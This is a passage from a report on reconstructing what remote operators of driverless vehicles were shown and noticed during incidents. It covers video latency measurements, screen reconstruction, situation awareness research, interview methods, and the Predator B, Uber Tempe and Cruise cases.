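Engineers call the delay between the camera lens and the operator's monitor "glass-to-glass" delay. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues measured it on a modified Kia Soul in Luxembourg in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025). They put a monitor with a running clock in front of the car's camera, placed the operator's view on a monitor beside it, and filmed both. The difference between the two displayed times was the delay. Over 100 readings it averaged 202 ms and ranged from about 150 to over 300 ms. The method is crude because the blurred digits were hard to read, and they put its accuracy at around 50 ms. They also timed a driving command to the car and back, which took 47 ms on average. One leg of that trip probably took about half as long, so most of the 202 ms must have arisen in the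 camera, the compression software and the display.

Provost and colleagues used a more precise method. They put an LED in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor, then timed the gap between the LED lighting and the sensor detecting it on the screen. They also timed how long the car took to respond to a turn of the remote steering wheel. Together the two delays averaged about 500 ms over commercial 4G and 5G networks. Steering accounted for up to 60% of that, which leaves around 200 ms for the video. The car was parked throughout, so the figure is a poor guide to the delay in a moving car that passes from one mobile mast to another. To measure the error in their equipment, the researchers put the LED right next to the sensor, where the true delay was practically zero, and got a reading of just under half a millisecond. Anyone who tests a company's workstation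 after an incident could run the same check.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) describes a similar test with an LED, in which most readings fell between 150 and 160 ms. The paper adds 18 to 20 ms for a 5G network, which suggests that the test video traveled over a local link. Its result is therefore not directly comparable with the 202 ms from Luxembourg, though both are called glass-to-glass latency.

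These are research prototypes, and the companies explain their own figures much less. The table gives the figures from their letters to Markey and later correspondence with his office.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | One way, from the vehicle to the operations center |
| Motional | 300 ms; 80 ms | Vehicle to operator; operator to vehicle |
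| Nuro | 200 ms | One way; its letter speaks of a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds |
| Tesla | None | |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad | Median one-way time to transmit "a piece of information" |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case |

Several of these numbers may describe only part of the video delay. Waymo defines latency as transmission time and does not say whether it includes encoding, decoding or display. If it excludes them, the picture a Waymo agent saw was typically more than 150 ms old, and the Luxembourg results suggest the difference could be large. The 150 ms figure is also a median, so half of all transmissions took longer. An investigator needs the delay for one session, perhaps on a congested network at the end of a football game.

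The figures also don't give the two intervals Markey asked about, which were the time from a vehicle's request until a person began to deal with it and the time from that person's action until the vehicle carried it out. Waymo came closest, saying that the average time from a request to the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's time to review the scene and respond.

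There is also no agreed limit for how long a delay can safely be. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An investigator therefore cannot settle a case by calling the delay acceptable or excessive, and has to work out how it affected the order of events.

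If nobody logged the delay during the session, the investigator can estimate it in two parts. Tests on the same models of camera, computer and monitor can show how long encoding, decoding and display usually take. The network delay varies from second to second, so it should come from the session's logs. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, a 2025 paper, measures total and network delay frame by frame, and an investigator would want a similar record. It also finds that the delay depends on the compression method, with H.265 giving the most consistent network delay and H.264 varying slightly more. Tests should therefore use the same compression method as the session.

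### A stop arm and a click

In an invented example that combines clock offset and video delay, a driverless car waits near a school bus and requests an operator's permission to proceed. The bus's stop arm opens at 10.0 s on the vehicle's clock, which runs 0.4 ± 0.1 s ahead of the server's. The video delay is between 0.3 and 0.8 s. The operator's approval reaches the server at 11.0 s on the server's clock, after 0.05 to 0.15 s in transit. Was the open arm on the operator's screen when she clicked?

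| Event | Calculation | Server's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Arm opens | 10.0 minus 0.3 to 0.5 | 9.5 to 9.7 s |
| Arm appears on the screen | Add 0.3 to 0.8 | 9.8 to 10.5 s |
| Operator clicks | 11.0 minus 0.05 to 0.15 | 10.85 to 10.95 s |

If the pane with the bus in it was visible, the arm was on the screen for between 0.35 and 1.15 s before the operator clicked. The minimum is the time from the latest the arm could have appeared to the earliest she could have clicked (10.85 − 10.5 = 0.35 s). The maximum uses the earliest appearance and the latest click (10.95 − 9.8 = 1.15 s).

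Now suppose that the network log is missing and the delay could have reached 1.5 s. The arm might then have appeared as late as 11.2 s, after the click. The exposure becomes −0.35 to 1.15 s, which includes both negative and positive values, so the investigator cannot tell whether the arm or the click came first. If the investigator can show that the delay was shorter than 1.15 s, then the arm appeared before the click, even if the exact delay is unknown. The video delay contributes 0.5 s of the 0.8 s of uncertainty in the original answer, so a better record of the delay would help more than a better estimate of the clocks.

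Small errors can distort a reconstruction as much as missing data. The vehicle's clock runs ahead, so the 0.4 s correction should be subtracted from its time. An investigator who adds it instead gets an exposure of −0.45 to 0.35 s, and would report that the operator may never have had a chance to see an arm that was certainly on the screen.

The full interval for the exposure is safer to report than the narrower one, roughly 0.5 to 1.0 s, that comes from taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Engineers often use that method for independent errors, but these may not be independent. A congested network could slow both the video and the reply, and both delays shorten the exposure.

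People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light they are waiting for comes on. Drivers who meet something unexpected usually take between one and two seconds to start braking. Neither figure applies exactly to an operator with a question to answer and a finger already on the mouse. If the exposure was 0.35 s, she had probably committed herself to the click before the arm could affect her answer. If it was 1.15 s, she might have had time to notice the arm and stop. The times support the conclusion that the arm was *shown* to her, but establishing whether she *noticed* it requires evidence of her attention.

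Waymo's "matter of seconds" suggests that an operator typically looks at a scene for longer than this arm had been open. The bus, and perhaps its flashing warning lights, may have been on the screen well before the arm moved, so an investigator should calculate separately how long each was visible. Delay matters only when something changed shortly before the operator replied. If the arm had been out for ten seconds, none of the delays in the companies' figures could have kept it off the screen.

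### Rebuilding the view

The calculation establishes when a picture could have appeared, but the workstation may have displayed it small, partly covered or not at all. The investigator therefore also needs to know which cameras the operator had selected. Some systems offer little choice of view. In the tests described in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, the vehicle joined the views from its front-left, front and front-right cameras into one picture, so all three had the same delay and a lost frame removed all of them. Where each camera has its own stream, one pane can show a more recent image than another. If the software did not log which pane the operator had enlarged, the investigator can still list the possible layouts and identify those in which the bus would have been visible.

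Image size matters as much as selection. A stop arm about 45 cm wide, seen from 40 meters by a camera with a 60-degree field of view, is about 37 pixels wide in an onboard recording 3,840 pixels across, and a reviewer can easily make out its shape. If the vehicle shrinks the picture to 1,280 pixels across before sending it, the arm is 12 pixels wide. In a pane that takes up 640 pixels of the operator's monitor, it is 6 pixels wide, and compression may then blur it into the side of the bus. Nuro says that its system adapts to network conditions. If that includes changing picture quality, the operator may have seen a good image from a camera at the start of a session and a poor one from the same camera at the end.

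Clear onboard recordings therefore mislead reviewers. A reviewer watches footage from the best camera at full size, with no missing frames or delay. She can pause, rewind and zoom, and she already knows that the arm matters. When she says that anyone could have seen it, she is describing her own view, not the operator's. A report that includes a still from the onboard recording should put an estimate of the operator's view next to it, printed at the size it appeared on the operator's monitor.

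Frame loss and freezing are harder to detect than blur. If the stream stops and the software keeps displaying the last frame, a frozen image of a quiet street looks just like live video. In a screen recording, the investigator can look for identical frames while the car's displayed speed keeps changing. Without a recording, the network log can show when the gap occurred, but not whether the operator saw a frozen picture, a black pane or a warning, because that depends on the software.

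Most screens also show more than video. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, reviewed more than 60 displays for remote operation and in-vehicle use, and sorted the information on them into 57 kinds. According to the paper, displays from Cruise, Motional and Zoox show an abstract drawing of the road and the detected objects beside several video streams. The companies have not shown their complete screens publicly, probably for competitive reasons. The drawing can matter more than the video. If the software mistook the school bus for a truck, the operator may have seen a blurred bus in one pane and a clearly drawn truck in another.

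Wolf and Diermeyer also designed two displays and tested them with 36 people. One keeps the same layout throughout, while the other shows less information when the vehicle is driving itself and more when it needs help. If the display changes like this, a screenshot from ten seconds before a request for help is poor evidence of what was on the screen afterwards.

The type of help the operator gives determines what the software draws over the video. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that lay several suggested paths over the scene for the operator to choose from, and others in which the operator outlines an object so that the vehicle can treat the area as free or blocked. A brightly colored path can cover the object it leads to. To make up for the delay, some remote driving displays also draw the vehicle and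 other moving objects where the software predicts they will be, so an operator may have seen a cyclist drawn at a spot the cyclist never reached.

Different parts of one screen can also show different moments. In the Luxembourg car that Testouri and colleagues tested, speed and steering data traveled separately from the video. Judging by the 47 ms round trip, the speed readout was probably well over 100 ms more recent than the video. A drawing of detected objects may also be ahead of the video or behind it. The investigator should calculate separately when each element that mattered was on screen.

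The rebuilt screen should include the car's question where it appeared, since the wording affects where an operator looks. An operator asked whether a bus has its signals on will probably look at the lights, and one asked whether the path is clear will look at the road. If the software attached a still image to the question, the operator may have correctly described a scene that had since changed.

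The best way to combine this evidence is to replay the session on the original workstation, or on an identical one running the software version used at the time. Engineers load the transmitted video, arrange the panes according to the logs, play back the operator's clicks at their original times, and record the screen. If the company did not keep the transmitted video, they can reduce the onboard recording to the same resolution and compression and remove the frames listed as lost in the network log. The resulting video is an estimate and should be labeled as one. Engineers can test the method by replaying another session that has a genuine screen recording and comparing the two. May Mobility's screen recordings should provide plenty of material for this test. A replay may still be wrong where the software recalculates its overlays instead of reading them from the log, since a newer detection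 model may recognize a bus that the old one missed.

### The Predator B control station

Investigators had to reconstruct a remote operator's view long before driverless taxis existed. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone on a US border patrol flight lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot was at Libby Army Airfield, in a control station with two nearly identical consoles. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to US Customs and Border Protection, which owned the drone, explains what each console did and what it probably displayed.

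The pilot normally flew from the first console, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. The consoles had levers that looked the same but did different things. On the console that was flying the drone, the lever's middle position cut off the engine's fuel. On the camera console, the middle position locked the opening of the camera's iris, and operators usually left the lever there. When the first console froze, the pilot moved to the second and transferred control without first matching the levers, and the engine stopped.

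The pilot said afterwards that he noticed the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. His main display at the second console showed no engine data, because a camera operator does not need them. The data were available on a lower display, among several highlighted warnings in no order of priority, and the system used one tone for every fault. In the terms used for operators of driverless cars, the console had probably *shown* him the engine failure, and he had *noticed* the loss of altitude but had not *understood* that he had cut off the fuel.

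The NTSB was more certain of some of these findings than of others. The pilot admitted that he had not matched the levers, and the investigators confirmed the position of the second lever from recorded data. For the blank main display, they had his account and their knowledge of how the system behaved when the drone switched to battery power and shut down functions such as its satellite link, so they wrote that the display was "likely" blank. The pilot also said that he found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen too. Telemetry, the data sent between the drone and the ground, showed that it had not, and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized the failure. A reconstruction needs to record both that the console was working and that he found this hard to tell.

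The rest of the evidence was less complete. A computer logbook showed nine console freezes in three months, two of them earlier on the day of the accident, which made the operator's account of the first freeze easier to believe. Air traffic control had recorded its radio calls with him, but nobody had recorded the later telephone calls or the conversations inside the control station. The NTSB said the lack of telephone recordings hampered its investigation and asked the agency to record all such conversations. Investigators also asked for design details of a proposed change to the consoles, but had not received them when the letter went out.

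Unlike an operator giving remote assistance, the pilot in this case was flying the aircraft. The case is still a good model because the investigators compared the pilot's account with the equipment and the recorded data, and described his display without claiming to have a picture of it. They still gave the probable cause as his failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor from the control station, and listed the repeated freezes as a contributing factor.

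### Writing a timeline entry

Investigators can collect these results in a timeline that other people can check. Each entry should give a time interval on the common clock, the source, the level of knowledge, the investigator's confidence and any conflicting evidence. The table shows possible entries for the invented stop-arm example, with a few further details.

| Server's clock | Event | Source | Level | Confidence | Conflicting evidence |
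|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 to 9.7 s | Stop arm opens | Vehicle log; onboard recording | None (event in the street) | High | Bus camera gives 9.9 s, but nobody has checked its clock |
| By 10.5 s | Video of the open arm reaches the workstation | Network log | *Sent* | High | None found |
| 9.8 to 10.5 s | Arm appears in the front pane | Calculation from capture time and delay; replay | *Shown* | Medium | In one possible layout, a map covers the pane |
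| 10.85 to 10.95 s | Operator clicks to let the car proceed | Server log, corrected for transit | None (operator's action) | High | None found |
| Before the click, if at all | Operator notices the arm | Interview | *Noticed* | Low | She remembers the bus but is unsure about the arm |

An event's description should claim only what its source supports. "Arm appears in the front pane" describes what was on the monitor. "Operator sees arm" adds a claim about the operator, so it needs a separate entry. The click has no level because the operator could have clicked whether or not she had noticed the arm.

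Confidence ratings are useful only if the investigator defines them. In this table, *high* means a direct record whose timing somebody has checked, *medium* means a calculation or replay based on measured values, and *low* means one person's recollection or an assumption. A narrow interval does not by itself justify a high rating, because an investigator may know to a tenth of a second when a frame would have appeared and still be unsure whether the pane was open.

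Conflicting evidence should stay in the table even after the investigator has decided which source to believe. The investigator should not average the bus camera's 9.9 s with the vehicle's 9.6 s, because one of the two clocks may be off. If somebody later checks the bus camera and finds it accurate, the arm opened later than the table says, the exposure shrinks, and every entry that depends on the opening time has to change. The source column should therefore identify the exact file and the part of it that the investigator used. The Cruise inquiry, which involved video clips of different lengths, shows why this matters.

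The timeline should also have entries for gaps, because a reader who sees a blank will probably assume that nothing happened. If no video arrived between 10.1 and 10.3 s, the entry should record that and cite the log that shows it. If the company deleted the log, the entry should record the deletion instead.

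## Judging what the operator noticed and understood

A record of where an operator was looking can't prove that she noticed an open stop arm, even when a timeline shows that it was on her screen before she clicked. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and put a picture of a gorilla, far bigger than any nodule, into one of the scans. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, though an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

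Investigators therefore have to use indirect evidence to infer what the operator noticed and understood. This evidence includes research on how people take in remote scenes, the operator's own account, tests of other operators, and any recordings of the operator at work.

### Joining a scene midway

Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness. Most use a three-level model by Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer. For a driver behind a school bus, *perception* is seeing the flashing red lights, *comprehension* is realizing that children are boarding and that traffic must stop, and *projection* is expecting a child to step into the road. This report uses *noticed* for perception and *understood* for comprehension with as much projection as the decision needed. Shi and colleagues place selective attention, such as moving the eyes towards something,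 before conscious perception. This fits the case of the radiologists who looked at the gorilla but never saw it.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that the model, which usually describes somebody who has been present from the start, needs adjusting for a remote operator who joins partway through. A driver who comes up behind a bus has watched it slow down and felt her own car brake. A remote operator hasn't, and must work out the scene from scratch. A camera view also gives her weaker cues to depth, because nearby objects shift less against the background than they would for someone in the car. She feels no motion, and any sound is of poor quality and competes with the noise of the control room. Some remote operators have compared the work to driving deaf or playing a game, and Mutzenich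 and colleagues worry that this detachment makes the risks seem smaller.

Remote operators have some advantages too. The vehicle's sensors may pick up things a driver would overlook, and at least one supplier lets operators replay the minutes before the request. If an operator used such a replay, the investigator has to count it as part of what she was *shown*.

Operators can also misunderstand a clear picture. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a 2002 robot rescue competition where an operator turned his robot's camera to one side for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

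How long an operator takes to grasp a scene depends heavily on what they know about the problem. In older field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed and 162 seconds when it could not give a cause. Those vehicles were crossing rough terrain, so the times can't be assumed to hold for a taxi on a city street, but the gap is a good reason to recover the exact wording of the vehicle's request. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites earlier research estimating that people in a car that asks them to take over need 7 to 12 seconds to regain awareness and up to 20 seconds to judge the relative speeds of surrounding traffic.

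Waymo's agents typically spend a few seconds on a request, which may be enough for a narrow question, since checking whether a bus has its lights on takes much less time than understanding a whole junction. But an operator can answer such a question correctly without noticing a child on the sidewalk.

### What experiments on remote operators have found

Companies have a financial reason to give each operator more vehicles. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of doing so with 23 people who guided simulated cars through road works. One to four cars needed help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them. Participants rated their workload on 20-point scales. The researchers measured how far the cars strayed from the middle of a lane, adding up the distances for all active cars ten times a second.

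| Cars asking at once | Rated workload | Total lane deviation | Deviation per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 168 | 168 |
| 2 | 7.77 | 355 | 178 |
| 3 | 8.85 | 566 | 189 |
| 4 | 9.54 | 686 | 171 |

The last column, the total divided by the number of cars, shows that most of the increase in deviation came from having more cars to count. When deviation was averaged over the distance covered, performance was 17% to 34% worse with several cars than with one. The clearer effect of adding cars was neglect, as participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer, especially when they had to draw each path by hand instead of choosing from suggested ones. When several cars needed help, participants also spent over a quarter of their viewing time on a secondary panel.

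An investigator should therefore find out what else was waiting for the operator's attention. The experiment can't be used to estimate how much a second request would have impaired her, because the participants were young and had no experience of the job, and the researchers deliberately left out video delay.

Distraction can delay a remote driver's response far more than the network does. Newcastle University (2024) reported that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds when the vehicle needed them to step in, and delayed their decisions by 4.2 seconds. The longest video delay that any company reported to Senator Markey was half a second.

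Almost all the evidence on delay itself comes from remote driving. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove a simulated city route with delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. The longer delay did not significantly worsen their driving or increase their workload, though they steered and braked slightly more sharply. A sample of 29 could easily miss a small effect, and the paper cites an earlier study in which drivers with a 500-millisecond delay went 30% slower and strayed 148% further from their path. The simulator delayed the car's response to commands, not the picture. That is a reasonable way to study steering, but it provides little evidence about operators who approve a maneuver based on an outdated image.

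What operators notice also depends on the display. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, gave 37 licensed drivers a remote assistance task at a busy simulated junction. The camera's perspective affected how long they took to decide, and the best perspective depended on the scenario. Drawing boxes around the relevant road users helped make up for fog. But in Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), people who had a rear view as well as the front camera showed worse situation awareness than people without the rear view.

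Results from studies in which people only watch a display may not apply to driving. Earlier research of that kind suggested that an overhead view could make important features harder to spot. But in *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people steered a real car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course. They finished faster with a display that combined the camera with an overhead view from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. An investigator who wants to know what an operator could have noticed on one company's display should probably test that display, since published averages come from other displays.

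The operator's experience also matters. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyzes remote driving on streets in Las Vegas, where safety-related events such as braking late for traffic signs were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 km of experience. The file should therefore include an operator's logged hours or distance as well as her certificates.

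When an operator says "I had a good picture of the scene", that is mainly evidence of how confident she was. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison which found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness follow confidence more closely than accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 18 people watched for vehicles or drones converging on their own vehicle or drone. Each person tried the task with screens, with a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, and with both. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. The vest may have given them more information about where the hazards were, or it may only have made them more confident.

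*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* found that remote operators were more likely to intervene when their display lacked a visual alert, although it had predicted that they would miss more hazards. It attributes the increase partly to a psychological pressure to act. An operator who stopped a car just before a crash may therefore have seen the danger, or may have been uneasy because her display gave her no reassurance.

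### Interviewing the operator

Researchers can pause a simulation and ask participants what they know at that moment, but an investigator has to ask after the incident, and the way she asks can change the answer. For example, "Did you see the stop arm?" tells an operator that there was a stop arm. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) had ten people watch driving videos and, whenever one stopped, describe aloud what was happening and what might happen next. They chose this method because fixed questions limit what people report.

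A sound order for the interview is:

1. Interview the operator as early as possible, preferably before the end of the shift, and apart from colleagues and supervisors. Ask whom she has already spoken to about the incident and what footage she has seen.
2. Ask her to picture the room, the desk and what she was doing before the request came in. Then let her describe the whole session without interruption, before she sees any video, log or news report.
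3. Have her sketch the screen from memory, with the position of each pane and anything that covered one.
4. Replay only what her workstation received, at its original size and speed. Keep anything she adds separate from her first account.
5. Replay it again and stop at each decision. Ask what she was looking at, what she expected to happen, what else she could have done and what would have changed her mind.
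6. Record the exact words of the questions as well as the answers.

The operator sees the onboard recording last, if at all. Her exact words matter because investigators who summarize them tend to turn a statement at one level of knowledge into a claim at the next. If she says "there was a bus" and the investigator writes "operator observed stopped school bus", the investigator has credited her with noticing that the bus had stopped and understanding what kind of bus it was.

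The early steps come from the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed for police witnesses in the 1980s. Interviewers ask people to put themselves back in the original setting and report everything, however trivial. Köhnken and colleagues (1999) combined 55 comparisons of cognitive and ordinary interviews and found that people gave many more correct details in cognitive interviews, along with a few more wrong ones. In cognitive interviews 85% of the details were correct, against 82% in ordinary ones, so an investigator who gets 40 details from a cognitive interview should still expect about six of them to be wrong.

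The questions about decisions come from the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) described after studying how fire commanders and other experienced people make choices under pressure. The interviewer goes over one incident several times, first to establish the sequence of events, then to ask about cues, goals and alternatives at each decision, and finally to ask what might have gone differently. The method is good at bringing out knowledge that people use without mentioning it, such as an operator's habit of checking a bus's lights before its arm. There is much less evidence on whether the accounts are accurate, because researchers have seldom had a recording to check them against. The "what if" questions invite speculation, so they should come last.

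Showing an operator video too early can cause lasting errors in their account of the incident. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car that stopped at a road sign and then hit a pedestrian, and later asked them a question that mentioned either the correct sign or a different one. When the students were then asked to pick the slide they had seen, 75% of those who had heard the correct sign chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had heard the wrong one. Psychologists have argued since about whether the false detail replaces the memory or fills a gap in it, but an investigator gets the wrong answer in both cases.

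Genuine footage can also distort an account by narrowing it. In an experiment on body-worn police cameras by Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), people who watched the footage before giving their account reported more of what the camera had recorded and less of what it had missed. The problem is worse for a remote operator, because the onboard recording may show things that never reached her screen, and after watching it she may sincerely remember seeing them during the incident.

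Colleagues can also contaminate an operator's memory. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two people in each pair films of the same event from different angles, then let some of the pairs talk about it. Of those who talked, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have heard from the other person. Control rooms are open offices with supervisors on the floor, so an operator may have discussed a serious crash with several people before any investigator calls. May Mobility's practice of simulating an event and counseling the operator could have the same effect if it comes before the interview.

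Some operators will remember nothing about the session. If a car passed a school bus and nobody was hurt, the session was one short exchange among many that day, and the operator may not learn of the incident until weeks later. If asked what she did, she may describe what she always does. "I always check the lights" is useful evidence about her habits and training, but not about that session. The investigator should record "I don't remember" as an answer and not press for more, because pressure encourages guessing.

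Operators may also hold back in interviews because they fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted, or because a lawyer has told them to say nothing. The NTSB allows anyone it interviews to bring a representative. Some operators work for contractors overseas, and others leave their jobs before anyone questions them, so a later investigator may have no interviews to use, as in the Cruise case.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

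Once people know that a crash happened, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants given only the facts available beforehand, 24% said the city should take the precaution. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

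Knowing the outcome affects experts' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anesthesiologists review cases in which the patient had suffered an injury, varying only whether it was temporary or permanent. Describing the injury as permanent lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points. A panel of experienced remote operators may judge a colleague just as harshly when an injury followed the colleague's answer.

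Since warnings don't work well, the best remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewers. An investigator can stop the replay at the moment the operator answered and ask the reviewers what they would have answered. But people who receive a clip from an investigator assume that something went wrong in it. Mixing the clip with others from uneventful sessions helps, as long as clips from incidents stay rare. If half of the clips come from crashes, the reviewers will search every frame for a hazard. For a famous crash, it may be impossible to find an experienced operator who doesn't recognize it from the clip.

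A reviewer who already knows the outcome can still go through the session moment by moment. She watches at normal speed until the first decision, then writes down what she can see, what she expects and what she would do before continuing. She may not revise her earlier notes, so other people can see where her judgment changed, but she still knows the outcome throughout. Pausing also gives her time to think that the operator didn't have, so she should first watch the whole session without stopping.

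The strongest test is to put comparable operators through the same session, with the same software, question and time pressure. Suppose 20 operators see the replay of the bus and answer as they would at work. Afterwards, 14 mention the stop arm and 6 don't. The 6 all let the car proceed, and so does one of the 14. So 6 of the 7 who gave the real operator's answer had not noticed the arm. That is some evidence that she hadn't noticed it either, and better evidence than a reviewer's opinion that nobody could have missed it.

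But 20 operators is a small sample. If 14 of them notice the arm, the proportion of all such operators who would notice it could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The test also probably overstates how many would have noticed the arm at work, because people who know they are being tested pay closer attention than people near the end of a long night shift. If the company has retrained its operators on school buses since the incident, the results may reflect the new training more than the old. And even if 19 of the 20 noticed the arm, the operator who answered that day might have been an exception.

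### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was not a remote operator, but the case is the best example of what records can establish about an operator's attention, because investigators had video of her face and a log from a streaming service.

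The cabin video showed which way she was looking. Tempe police counted 204 times that she looked down during the last 11.8 miles, and calculated that her eyes were off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds out of nearly 22 minutes, or 31% of the time. The NTSB found that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Police, using the same video, estimated that she looked up half a second before the impact. At roughly 40 mph, the car travelled about 9 meters in the time between those two estimates.

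According to its log, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. During that glance, Vasquez was therefore looking down for almost all of the time in which she could have seen Herzberg, and nothing in the car prompted her to look up.

The video couldn't show what the operator was looking at. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the automated driving system's display in the center of the dashboard, as her job required, and that she had not been using her phones. Police then obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that her account had played the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes, until 9:59 p.m., around the time of the crash. The records contradicted her statement about the phones, but they didn't prove that she was watching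 the show, since she could have been only listening. Her lawyers later said that she was listening to it and had been looking at work messages on a different phone.

The NTSB (2019) concluded that Vasquez was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. No court tested the competing explanations. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019.

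The video showed when the operator was not looking at the road, the car's log showed what there was to see, and the streaming log made one explanation of her glances less credible. The video is strong evidence that she did not notice Herzberg while she was looking at her knee, because it is very hard to notice a pedestrian that way. If it had shown her facing the windshield, it would not have proved that she saw Herzberg.

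### Recording attention in a control room, and the objection to it

Equivalent records for a remote operator would include a video of her face, a recording of her screen on the same clock, and a log of every program open on the workstation. The face video alone would be less useful than in Tempe, because a safety driver who looks down has stopped looking at the road, while a remote operator who looks at her monitor could be studying the bus, reading the question or dealing with another car. An eye tracker can help distinguish these activities. Colley and colleagues logged their participants' gaze 60 times a second and sorted it into four areas of the screen.

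A good eye tracker may be off by about one degree in everyday use. That is an error of 1.1 cm, or nearly 50 pixels, at 65 cm from a 27-inch monitor like the one in Colley and colleagues' experiment. The stop arm in the earlier example was only 6 pixels wide in its pane. The tracker could show that the operator was looking at the pane with the bus in it, and perhaps at the bus, but not whether the operator was looking at the arm or the lights next to it.

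A personal phone is harder to deal with because the company can't log its use and police need a warrant for the records. The company can ban phones from the control room, but then the investigator needs evidence that it enforced the ban.

Workers have good reasons to object to this monitoring. A face camera and an eye tracker record blinks, yawns and moods for a whole shift to capture a few seconds that may never be needed. Managers will be tempted to use the data to rank and dismiss people. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but some evidence that it increases stress. If stress makes operators less attentive, monitoring could contribute to the errors it is meant to explain. Many operators work for contractors in countries where they have little power to refuse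 monitoring.

An investigation needs only a small part of these data. The workstation could store gaze and face video in a buffer that is overwritten every hour, and save it only when a vehicle reports a collision or someone files a complaint. Investigators could have access while supervisors did not. Aviation has had a similar arrangement for decades. Cockpit voice recorders run on every airliner, and US law bars the NTSB from releasing the recordings to the public, though it can publish transcripts. The workstation's recordings can also protect an operator whom the company blames for missing something, if they show that she was looking at the right pane and that the image in it was blurred.

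This reply answers the complaint about constant surveillance better than the complaint about how others will use the data. An hour-long buffer would miss incidents that come to light a week later, as the school bus cases tend to, and lengthening it to catch them would increase the surveillance. A promise that supervisors won't see the recordings doesn't bind a prosecutor with a warrant, and in Tempe the cabin video became evidence against the operator. Airline pilots have strong unions and long experience with the bargain, but those unions still oppose the cockpit video cameras that the NTSB has recommended since 2000.

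Some companies, including May Mobility and Tesla, already monitor their operators' screens or attention for their own purposes. Where such monitoring exists, the workers have already lost that privacy, and it is hard to justify refusing the same records to someone investigating an injury. Where it doesn't exist, a synchronized screen recording with a log of clicks and camera choices is the least intrusive place to start, because it records the work without recording the worker's face. Investigators would often remain uncertain about what the operator *noticed*, but they could settle most disputes about what the operator was *shown*.

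## The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Remote operators in Scottsdale, Arizona, connected to the car within seconds. Nobody has published a recording of an operator's screen from that night, and investigators have had to infer what the operators knew from video clips, engineering data, internal messages and a colleague's notes.

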